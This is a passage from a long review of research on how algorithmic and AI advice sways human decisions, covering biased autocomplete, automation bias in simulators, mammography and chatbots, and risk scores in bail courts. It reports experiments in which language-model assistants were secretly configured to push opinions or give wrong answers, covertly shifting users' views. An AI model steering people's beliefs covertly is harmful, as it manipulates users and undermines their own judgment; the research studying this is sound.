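Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant built on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, that suggested how to continue their text whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to argue either for or against social media. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

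Some of this was convenience, since the effect was larger among people who finished in under 160 seconds. But on average, people still wrote 63% of their sentences without help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. The assistant also seemed to change their views as well as their writing. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone.

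Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later found the same thing with newer models, in two experiments with 2,582 people published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people who wrote about standardised testing with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggestions. In the second experiment, the researchers measured opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking weeks beforehand, and people again moved towards the assistant's side. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

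A person can reject every bad suggestion and still end up with a one-sided text. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of writing with an opinionated assistant, found that people accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they considered. This resembles the filtered set in the benefits office. If a draft letter gives four reasons for reducing a payment, the officer may check all four carefully and never think of the reason not to reduce it.

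The length of the suggestions may also matter. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of predictive text, cites earlier evidence that whole paragraphs influence people's opinions more than shorter suggestions do. That would be a concern for drafted letters, which are longer still. But an officer who writes such letters every week knows the subject better than someone paid $1.50 to write a single post, and may be harder to sway. None of these experiments followed people for long enough to show whether their new opinions lasted.

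### The same information in a different form

Many of these comparisons vary the information people receive as well as how it is presented. People shown a label don't see the score behind it, and in the 2023 experiment, people who wrote without the assistant read none of its arguments. To isolate the effect of presentation, a researcher has to give everyone the same information.

In the first experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, one group had no autocomplete but read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. Dolan reports that their opinions moved less than those of people who saw such arguments as suggestions while typing. The two conditions weren't perfectly matched, because the suggestions also arrived later and continued the person's own sentences. Williams-Ceci proposed that people may adjust their stated opinion to fit what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or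 have the arguments fresher in mind. The last explanation fits most easily with the shift among people who accepted no suggestions, though reading the suggestions may also have changed what they wrote.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants about the bias before they started and others just after they finished, but neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions. Williams-Ceci wondered whether a warning would have to appear alongside each suggestion to work. The record of drug alerts suggests that people would soon learn to dismiss such warnings.

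Two other changes made no clear difference in the emissions experiment, where extra typing had reduced corrections. Beck and colleagues offered half the workers a 75 pence bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, which may have been too small or too unlikely to motivate them. They also showed some workers three correct figures first and others three wrong ones. Those who started with the wrong figures were no better at spotting later errors.

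The workers' attitude to AI did matter. Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of them a week earlier, and those who thought well of AI and automation let more wrong figures through than the sceptics did. The sceptics rejected more correct figures but were still more accurate overall. Because the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. Still, two people shown the same table and the same suggested figure can evidently give that figure very different weight.

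## How can influence be told apart from agreement?

An office that wants to know how much a program influences its officers usually has only the agreement rate, which doesn't show how often they would have agreed anyway. Suppose officers match the program's recommendation in 95 of 100 cases. If they would have matched it in 95 cases without seeing it, the program may have changed nothing. If they would have matched it in only 85, the program changed their decision in 10 of the 15 cases where their own judgment went against it, provided it only ever moved officers towards its advice.

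But people sometimes move away from advice. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) sorts decisions into four classes by what a person would decide with and without the recommendation. The last two columns show two ways the number of matches can rise from 85 to 95.

| Class | Matches without seeing the advice | Matches after seeing it | Nobody reacts against the advice | Officers react against it 3 times |
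|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always aligned | Yes | Yes | 85 | 82 |
| Yielding | No | Yes | 10 | 13 |
| Never aligned | No | No | 5 | 2 |
| Contrarian | Yes | No | 0 | 3 |

The two agreement rates show only that the officers deferred, or yielded, in 10 to 15 cases. Even if both rates were 95%, the officers could have deferred in up to five cases, offset by an equal number of decisions that went the other way.

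A low agreement rate doesn't rule out influence either. The doctors in Medina overrode about 92% of their drug-interaction warnings, but a warning appears only after a doctor has chosen the drug. Without the warnings, nearly all of the 547 orders where the doctors didn't override would presumably have gone through.

Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an office's totals. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial in which a judge saw a risk tool's bail recommendations in only some cases. The judge's decisions matched the tool in about 70% of cases when the judge couldn't see the recommendation and 75.5% when the judge could. Yet the judge released 705 of 943 people without a cash deposit in one group and 705 of 948 in the other. Anyone who compared only these totals would have concluded that the tool made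 no difference.

### Finding the missing comparison

An officer can't decide the same case both with and without advice and come to it fresh each time. Researchers therefore have to approximate this comparison, and each method has its own weaknesses.

The simplest method is to have people commit to an answer, then show them the advice and let them change their minds. This procedure is the usual one in laboratory research, and it provides the measure known as weight of advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 used this procedure and four showed the advice from the start. Some studies used both.

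Asking for a first answer may change how people treat the advice. An officer who has already written "no change" has thought about the file and may not want to back down, whereas in her ordinary work she sees the recommendation as soon as she opens the file. The experiment also needs a group that gets a second look without advice, which the study of pathology experts lacked. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when the first answer matches the advice. The advice may have kept someone from reconsidering, but this design won't show it.

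Researchers can also plant wrong advice, as Beck and colleagues did with their emissions figures. If people adopt a recommendation that a competent person would be unlikely to come up with alone, the program is probably the reason. Researchers still need a group who judge the same cases without the advice, because people make some of the same mistakes on their own.

Planted errors may also be unlike real ones. A real program tends to go wrong on odd or badly documented cases, which are hard for the officer too. Too many planted errors can also make people distrust the program. Wang and Baiocchi cite studies in which an algorithm's early mistakes made people sceptical, so they later relied on it too little. The method is largely confined to laboratories because it would be unethical to plant a wrong recommendation in a real claimant's file.

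A fairer test for a working office is to show the advice in a random selection of cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, did this. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses an arrested person's age and criminal record to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. Court staff calculated the scores and recommendation for every case, but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. The researchers also had the hidden recommendations, so they could count how often the judge's decisions matched advice the judge hadn't seen.

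This design gives averages, so it can't identify the decisions in which the judge yielded. It also needs many cases. Even with 1,891 cases, the rise in agreement of 5.6 percentage points had a standard error of 2 points, so the true rise could plausibly be anything from about 2 points to nearly 10. Hiding a ranking is harder than hiding a score, since the files have to be in some order. Expedia could show hotels in random order, but a benefits office that did the same would have to work through its files in a poor order for some weeks.

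If an office won't hide any of the program's output, a researcher can look for a threshold in the program. Ben-Michael and colleagues mention several earlier studies that did this. Suppose officers reduce the payment for 30% of households that score 0.79, just below the line for "high risk", and 45% of those that score 0.81, just above it. The label is the most likely explanation for the 15-point gap.

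But this comparison shows the label's effect only on households near 0.80. The effect may be different for those at 0.97, and the comparison doesn't show what officers would do without the program. It also fails if something else changes at the same score, such as a rule that a second officer reviews every "high" file, or if staff can adjust an entry to move a household past the cutoff. And it needs a finely graded score. Two of the Public Safety Assessment's scores have only six levels, so people on neighbouring levels may differ a good deal.

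### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

These comparisons can show how much advice changes people's answers, but not whether they were right to change them. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed two measures for this and applied them in an experiment with 200 participants. Both measures start from the answer a person gives before seeing the advice.

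Of the cases where a person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, relative AI reliance is the share in which she switched to the right answer. Of the cases where her first answer was right and the advice was wrong, relative self-reliance is the share in which she kept her answer.

Suppose an officer judges 100 files before she sees the program's recommendations, and somebody later establishes the right answer for each. She and the program agree on 70. On another 20, she was wrong and the program was right. She switched to its answer on 12 of them, so her relative AI reliance is 60%. On the other 10, she was right and the program was wrong. She kept her answer on 7 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 70%. Her final agreement rate is 85%, which is not enough to calculate either measure.

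A colleague who gave the same first answers but always switched to the recommendation would score 100% and 0%. She would get 20 of the 30 contested files right, one more than the first officer, without using any judgment. But she would accept 10 wrong recommendations instead of 3, and the office may well consider those mistakes more serious.

The first officer can tell good advice from bad to some extent, since she follows good advice 60% of the time and bad advice 30% of the time. Her colleague always follows both. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise separates how often people follow advice from how well they can judge it.

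A change to a program can improve one measure of reliance and worsen another. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw the AI's advice explained with examples were more likely to adopt correct advice than people who saw only the features behind it. They were also less likely to reject wrong advice than people who got no explanation, though the size of this second effect is uncertain, with a range of 1.0% to 24.6%.

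A score that combines responses to correct and incorrect advice can rise just because people follow the AI more often, if the AI is usually right. This probably happened in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where adding explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overrode incorrect advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. There was also no detectable difference between the explanations' effect on how people treated correct advice and their effect on how people treated incorrect advice.

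Most of the evidence from these measures also comes from people with no special knowledge of the task. Among their 22 studies, Raees and Papangelis counted 20 with novices and only two with people experienced in the subject or in using AI.

### When nobody learns the right answer

Researchers in a laboratory know the right answers, but a court often never learns whether a decision was correct. If a judge releases someone who then misses a hearing, the mistake is on record. If the person stays in jail because they can't pay the bail the judge set, nobody learns whether they would have turned up. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. It makes strict judges look better than they are, because needless detentions are never recorded as errors.

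Imai and colleagues dealt with this by sorting arrested people into three types, based on how they would behave if the judge released them and if the judge detained them. "Safe" people would stay out of trouble either way, "risky" people would get into trouble either way, and "preventable" people would get into trouble only if released. The researchers assumed that nobody would get into trouble if detained but stay out of it if released. A helpful tool should make the judge more lenient with safe people and stricter with preventable people.

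The court's records don't show which type each person belongs to, but researchers can still find the direction of the tool's effect on each type by choosing at random when the judge sees it. They assume, for example, that anyone who is released and stays out of trouble is safe. If a larger share of all cases end that way when the judge sees the tool, the tool has made the judge more lenient with safe people. The data also set upper and lower limits on the size of the effect.

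To get a single estimate, Imai and colleagues had to assume that the recorded facts, such as age and criminal history, covered everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour. This is doubtful, because a defence lawyer may tell the judge about a job or a family that isn't in the data. So they also calculated how the estimates would change if an unrecorded factor linked the decision to the person's risk, either weakly or strongly.

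Ben-Michael and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, avoided that assumption by asking only whether the tool changed the number of mistakes. They counted two kinds, releasing someone who then gets into trouble and setting bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released. Suppose a trial produced these results:

| Per 1,000 cases | Without the tool | With the tool |
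|---|---|---|
| Released, stayed out of trouble | 600 | 620 |
| Released, got into trouble | 150 | 140 |
| Bail set, nobody knows what would have happened | 250 | 240 |

Because the groups were chosen at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge released 20 more of these people with the tool than without it, and so must have set bail needlessly for 20 fewer. The judge also released 10 fewer people who got into trouble, which makes 30 fewer mistakes in all. The total number of mistakes is still unknown, and could have fallen from 170 to 140 or from 400 to 370.

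This sum weights both mistakes equally, though the method works with any other weighting. The sum is valid only if the tool affects people solely through the judge's decision. It would be wrong if the judge told people their scores and this frightened some of them into turning up. Under the simpler question, setting bail for a "risky" person counts as correct even though it prevents nothing.

### Using the same tool every day

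In the bail trial, the same judge decided cases with and without a printout. If the judge applied what they learned from the printouts to the other cases, the two groups would look more alike than they should. Imai and colleagues tested for this carry-over and found none but, according to Wang and Baiocchi, acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect it.

Wang and Baiocchi's July 2026 paper is about how people's use of a tool changes with exposure to it. Suppose a benefits office randomly divides its officers into four groups and checks their decisions in week 20.

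| History with the program | Correct decisions in week 20 |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| Got it for the first time this week | 80% |
| Have had it every week | 74% |
| Had it every week until now, and lost it this week | 66% |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, each the difference between two of these rows. The global effect of having the program all along is a gain of 4 points (74 − 70). It is the sum of an immediate effect of +10 (80 − 70) and a habituation effect of −6 (74 − 80). The skilling effect is −4 (66 − 70), so officers who lose the program do worse than those who never had it.

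A trial that measured only the global effect would miss how much more useful the program was at first. The habituation effect doesn't explain the decline, though. The officers may have begun to accept everything or to ignore everything, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing them as well.

A proposed "stepped double wedge" trial would measure all four effects. Some people have the tool throughout, some never have it, some get it at staggered dates, and the rest start with it and lose it at staggered dates. In any given week, researchers can compare people with each of the four histories.

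Randomising each case separately can't replace this, because everyone then uses the program some of the time. Suppose that constant use of a program would eventually make officers 20 points more likely to follow it, on top of its immediate effect. In a trial that shows it in half the cases, the habit grows only half as strong, and the trial misses 10 of the 20 points. In Wang and Baiocchi's model, if the program is right 80% of the time, the trial underestimates the long-run gain in accuracy by 6 points. If officers instead tire of the program's mistakes and start ignoring it, the trial overestimates how useful it will be. The model is very simple, and it assumes in both cases that people are no more likely to follow the program when it is right than when it is wrong.

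But the staggered design needs many more decision-makers. In simulations of growing automation bias, it estimated the global effect more accurately than case-by-case randomisation only with at least 175 decision-makers when automation bias was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. Wang and Baiocchi also reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic assistance published between January 2023 and June 2026, and the median trial had 89 decision-makers. In a typical trial, case-by-case randomisation may therefore estimate the global effect better despite its bias, though it can't separate the other three effects.

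Only 51 of the 274 trials examined how the effect changed with repeated use or whether it lasted afterwards. This count is approximate because an AI tool did the first pass, and the one human reviewer corrected its answer to this question 36 times.

Repeated use also makes it harder to tell what an officer would have decided unaided. After a year with the program, she may have learned to look for the same signs it does, so her decisions match its recommendations even when she can't see them. Researchers who hid the recommendation in half her cases would count those matches as her own judgment. To detect this influence, they would have to compare her with officers who had never used the program.

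## How often do people follow advice that is wrong?

An officer who has learned to look for the same signs as the program will probably miss what it misses. Psychologists were already planting wrong advice in flight simulators in the 1990s to measure how often people follow it when they could have caught the mistake.

### Students in a flight simulator

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who monitored a simulated flight with a computer's help to people who did so without it. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Over eight sessions, they had to respond to 100 events by pressing a button, for example when a gauge entered its red zone.

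Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. It failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instructions for six others. The researchers warned these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake and told them that the map and gauges were always right.

On average, students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% of the same events for students without an aid. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

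Many of the students who made these errors had probably stopped checking the aid against the gauges, rather than checked and believed the wrong one. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map. The students thought the aid was right a little over 80% of the time, when it was actually right about 94% of the time, so exaggerated trust doesn't explain the errors. They also knew that the gauges were right whenever the two disagreed.

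In Skitka's report, students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for students without it. The aid failed on 12 events but helped enough on the other 88 to make up for them. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid did better, which is true of the 12 events the aid missed but not of the whole task.

Skitka's group repeated the task with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, in which a co-pilot helped watch the instruments while also doing multiplication problems. Across both groups, they followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and the pairs did not do detectably better than the students working alone.

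### Radiologists reading mammograms

*Automation bias*, a systematic review focused on healthcare (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), noted that most studies found that clinicians performed better overall with decision-support software, but that researchers often overlooked the new errors the software could introduce.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured errors of this kind among 27 radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment. Each radiologist rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, and saw a suggested rating for each. They thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would trust the system, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

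| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the software's suggestion was right. They differed in skill only when it was wrong, so a hospital that tested its staff only on cases the software got right could not tell who would catch the software's mistakes. Even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong after a wrong suggestion.

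These figures compare the radiologists' accuracy after right and wrong suggestions, but don't show how accurate they would have been without any. If their accuracy without suggestions were 65%, for example, the drop from about 80% to 20% would include both a 15-point gain from right suggestions and a 45-point loss from wrong ones.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

More recent experiments have found both much lower rates and rates just as high. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). In each of ten rounds, a cadet had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the cadet then got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time.

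Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used only the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to identify it with certainty. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3% of rounds and the public in 18.2%. The paper also reports 3.9% and 9.0%, but these appear to be shares of all easy rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

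The real gap between the public and the cadets may be wider than these figures suggest. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice could mislead only people who had first answered correctly. In the practice rounds, the public got 52% right and the cadets 77%. The public therefore probably had fewer chances to be misled, but was misled more often.

The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues think it may be military training, which at West Point includes the use of AI, but they acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also more likely to have studied science or engineering (59% against 36%), and they took the test three years later, when AI was far more familiar. Any of these could explain some of the difference.

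### Asking a chatbot

In the flight simulator, the advice appeared whether or not anyone wanted it, but people usually choose to consult a chatbot. This difference affects how to count the errors.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people puzzles designed so that the intuitive answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

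In the first experiment, 359 participants each did seven puzzles. Of these, 238 had a chatbot built on GPT-4o on the same screen, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People who had it got 71.0% right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer wrongly.

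Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They found that people followed the chatbot's wrong answers 79.8% of the time. This figure covers only the puzzles on which people opened the chatbot, a little over half of the total. Many people would also have given the same wrong answer without the chatbot, since it was the answer that first comes to mind.

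The comparison group allows a rough estimate of how much harm the chatbot did. Its wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, from 45.8% to 31.5%. If the chatbot made no difference on puzzles where people left it closed, the whole loss came from the 52.8% of puzzles where they opened it, or about 27 points on those puzzles. So about one time in four, a wrong answer made people who opened the chatbot miss a puzzle they would otherwise have solved, which is still a lot, but far less than four times in five.

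The chatbot also made people more confident. People who used it rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. This is worrying because someone who feels sure of an answer has less reason to check it.

Wharton Executive Education (2026) summarizes the experiments for managers and reports the researchers' view that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. The experiments used seven trick questions, which are a narrow basis for such a broad claim. Chatbots normally get puzzles like these right, so it was reasonable to trust one. An office worker asking about an unusual benefits claim would have more reason to doubt the answer, but might also find it harder to tell that it was wrong.

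The form of the help may also matter. In *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, Spatola (2024) compared chatbot help that gave instructions, answers, or both. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), he writes that people relied more over time on a system designed for immediate efficiency, especially if it gave direct answers. When it later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to detect even obvious errors. The essay doesn't give the size of either effect. A likely reason for both is that people who follow instructions still have to do the work, so they may notice errors.

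### People who reject algorithms

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, a reaction known as algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) described the opposite pattern, algorithm appreciation, in which people doing structured tasks often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's.

The two findings are compatible because a person may prefer an algorithm's estimate to a stranger's, then stop using the algorithm after it makes a bad mistake. Neither finding shows how often people will notice a mistake.

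The newer experiments also show little sign of a general preference for or against algorithms. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds with advice from an AI and 6.1% with advice from a human analyst. For the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. How well tested the source was mattered more to the cadets, who changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told it had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told testing was still under way. The public hardly distinguished between the two. In Spatola's experiments on complex judgments, human expertise influenced people more than algorithmic expertise did.

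Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and they count this as algorithm aversion, which is probably a misreading. For the public, the figure is a share of 1,592 rounds, close to the roughly 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice of any kind that the design should have produced. The 45% therefore seems to include everyone who kept their first answer when the advice was right, and many of them must have kept it because it was already correct.

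Rejecting good advice can be disastrous. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

### Why the rates differ so much

The rates in these experiments range from about 8% to 80%, partly because they are percentages of different totals. The chatbot's 80% excludes people who didn't ask for its answer, and the cadets' 8% includes people who had already made the same mistake on their own. The 7% in the 2026 pathology study is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was accurate. The cadets also committed to an answer before they saw any advice, which may have made them reluctant to change it.

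But how often people followed wrong advice depended partly on whether they could see the mistakes. The aversion Dietvorst and colleagues described depends on noticing that the algorithm was wrong. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, some participants got feedback after each puzzle on whether they were right, and a bonus for correct answers. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for participants who got neither.

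They followed the chatbot's correct answers slightly more often than the others did (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling its good answers from its bad ones and hadn't turned against it in general. The experiment can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of the money. Officials often never learn which of their decisions were wrong, so they have little opportunity to develop an aversion to the advice.

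The effort of checking matters too. *Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment on choosing job applicants with an AI's help, found that the quality of people's decisions depended on how thoroughly they verified the AI's output. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites research in which people who checked more, for example by opening drug references, followed less wrong advice. But as the software improves, each check is less likely to find an error. In Skitka's flight simulator, a student would have had to check about 16 instructions to find a wrong one, while one of the radiologists would have found a wrong suggestion in every three or four of the last 40.

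This helps explain why people are more prone to automation bias when the software is highly accurate. They have less reason to check its advice and less practice at finding errors. Checking isn't always enough, though. The same paper on prescribing describes people who opened information showing that the advice was wrong and still followed the advice, perhaps because they looked at the information without taking it in.

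People's knowledge and their trust in the system explain some of the remaining variation. In the chatbot experiments, people who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers, and those who did better on a short reasoning test followed fewer. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy but made no clear difference to how often people who asked for the AI's answer followed it when it was wrong (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without).

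### From the laboratory to the job

Most participants in these experiments were students or paid volunteers. The evidence on pilots offers little reassurance that professionals do better, even though they know more and have more to lose.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulated flight in which the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would also show a real fire. Nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine. The same pilots wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that such a warning was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

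In *Automation Bias*, a study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, many pilots "remembered" seeing signs that they would have expected but that had not been there. An inquiry that relies on a professional's honest account of why she followed a system may therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

Mosier and colleagues also made some of the pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. If so, making an official formally responsible for a decision won't necessarily lead her to check the program's advice.

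Evidence from real medical practice is harder to find. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, cites a study in which a machine wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from patients' heart tracings. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. The acceptance rate is well below those in Skitka's and Dratsch's experiments, which suggests that clinicians catch most such mistakes. But the study apparently had no group reading the tracings unaided, and some clinicians would presumably have misread them without the machine.

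Newer software hasn't removed the problem. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists heavy workloads, complex tasks and lack of time among the things that make automation bias more likely. Real jobs have these conditions, but laboratory studies often leave them out.

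The laboratory results therefore give good reason to expect some professionals to follow wrong advice, but the percentages don't transfer directly to a hospital or a benefits office. Suppose 30 of every 100 suggestions are wrong, as in the later part of the mammogram experiment. A radiologist who follows half of the wrong ones makes 15 errors because of them. If the software were wrong only twice in 100, she might stop checking and follow both wrong suggestions, but she would make only two such errors.

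## Do judges and caseworkers follow risk scores?

Judges often go against risk scores, and child protection workers also use their own judgment a good deal. Researchers studying these tools in American courts mostly found smaller changes than reformers had hoped for. In the flight simulator and mammogram experiments, by contrast, people followed wrong advice that they could have caught.

### A bail judge in Wisconsin

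In the Dane County bail trial, showing the judge the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation made the judge agree with it somewhat more often but barely changed the share of people released without a cash deposit. Counts from Ben-Michael and colleagues show how both could happen.

| The tool's recommendation | Judge set cash bail without seeing it | Judge set cash bail after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
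| Release without a deposit | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The printout seems to have made the judge a little harsher with people for whom it recommended cash bail and a little more lenient with the others, and the two shifts cancelled out. Each shift is small enough that chance could explain much of it. It is clearer that the judge often departed from the recommendation. When the printout recommended cash bail, the judge still released 162 of 335 people (48%) without a deposit.

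The tool was generally harsher than the judge. It recommended cash bail for more than a third of people, and the judge set it for about a quarter. Seeing the recommendations did not detectably reduce the judge's mistakes.

A small overall effect can hide larger ones for particular groups. Imai and colleagues found some signs that the tool made the judge more lenient with women whatever their risk, and stricter with men the tool rated as risky. The judge released 79% of women without a deposit when he had no printout and 84% when he had one. For men, the figures were 74% and 72%. The data included only 400 women, so chance could easily have produced the difference. The tool had little effect on racial differences.

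These results come from a single judge and the first year of a 30-month trial. They don't show how the judge's colleagues would have responded, or whether the effect lasted.

### Adding a recommendation to a score

Evidence from Kentucky covers many more judges. Court officers there already scored each arrested person from 0 to 24 on a checklist, mostly about criminal history, and could tell the judge by phone whether the person's risk was low, moderate or high. A state law that took effect in June 2011 required officers to report this level every time. It also recommended that judges release people at low or moderate risk without requiring money. Judges could override the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk".

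In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score, since the checklist worked the same way before and after the law. In about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, the share of low- and moderate-risk people who didn't have to post money rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. There was no similar rise for high-risk people, who got no recommendation. If judges cared only about the predicted risk, recommendations based on that prediction should have changed nothing.

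Some of this rise may have come from judges who hadn't discussed the risk level before the law made it compulsory. Albright estimated that judges had used the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, Albright concluded that the recommendation alone increased release without money bail by 30% to 40% for people just below the high-risk cutoff. Judges had rarely released these people without money bail, so the increase comes to about five or six more people in every 100.

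A second check supports the same conclusion. Release without money also rose by about 15 points among people facing a minor charge, with no convictions and no missed hearings. Judges hardly needed a score to see that these people were low risk.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. In the model, a judge weighs the risk that money bail will keep someone in jail, which the judge would rather avoid, against the risk that the person will commit a crime or miss a hearing after being released, for which the public will blame the judge.

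Suppose a judge rates the harm of jailing someone at 10, and the harm to herself of being blamed if someone she releases gets into trouble at 30. She expects half of those who get money bail to stay in jail because they can't pay, so the expected harm of money bail is 5. If the person has a 20% chance of getting into trouble after release, the expected harm of release is 6, so she sets money bail. If a recommendation from the legislature reduces the blame by a third, the expected harm of release falls to 4, and she releases the person even though her estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

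The data also fit other explanations. Judges may have thought that legislators were entitled to set bail policy, or found it easier to follow the recommendation than to give a reason for overriding it. Albright also cites Hausman's study of the US immigration agency ICE, where release rates fell by 50% after the agency removed release recommendations from its tool. But the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain the whole fall.

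The effect in Kentucky was large, but judges still overrode the recommendation very often. After the law, the rate of release without money bail was about 46%, and judges still required money from more than half of the people for whom the law recommended release without it. The legislators had set a standard much more lenient than existing practice. About 90% of cases qualified for the lenient recommendation, while judges had been releasing only 32% of people without money bail.

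The change also faded. The Intercept (2020) describes a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, in which release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law. More than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson attributed this to judges returning to their old habits. Kentucky also replaced the original checklist with a new tool after June 2013, which may have contributed. The theory about blame doesn't easily explain the fading, because a recommendation should protect a judge as well in its fifth year as in its first. Albright's data end in June 2013, so they can't show how much of the recommendation's own effect lasted.

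The rise in release without bail did not necessarily reduce the number of people in jail, even while it lasted. According to a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, a lawyers' organisation, reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. Some of the people Kentucky's judges released without bail would presumably have paid bail and gone home anyway.

### Sentencing in Virginia

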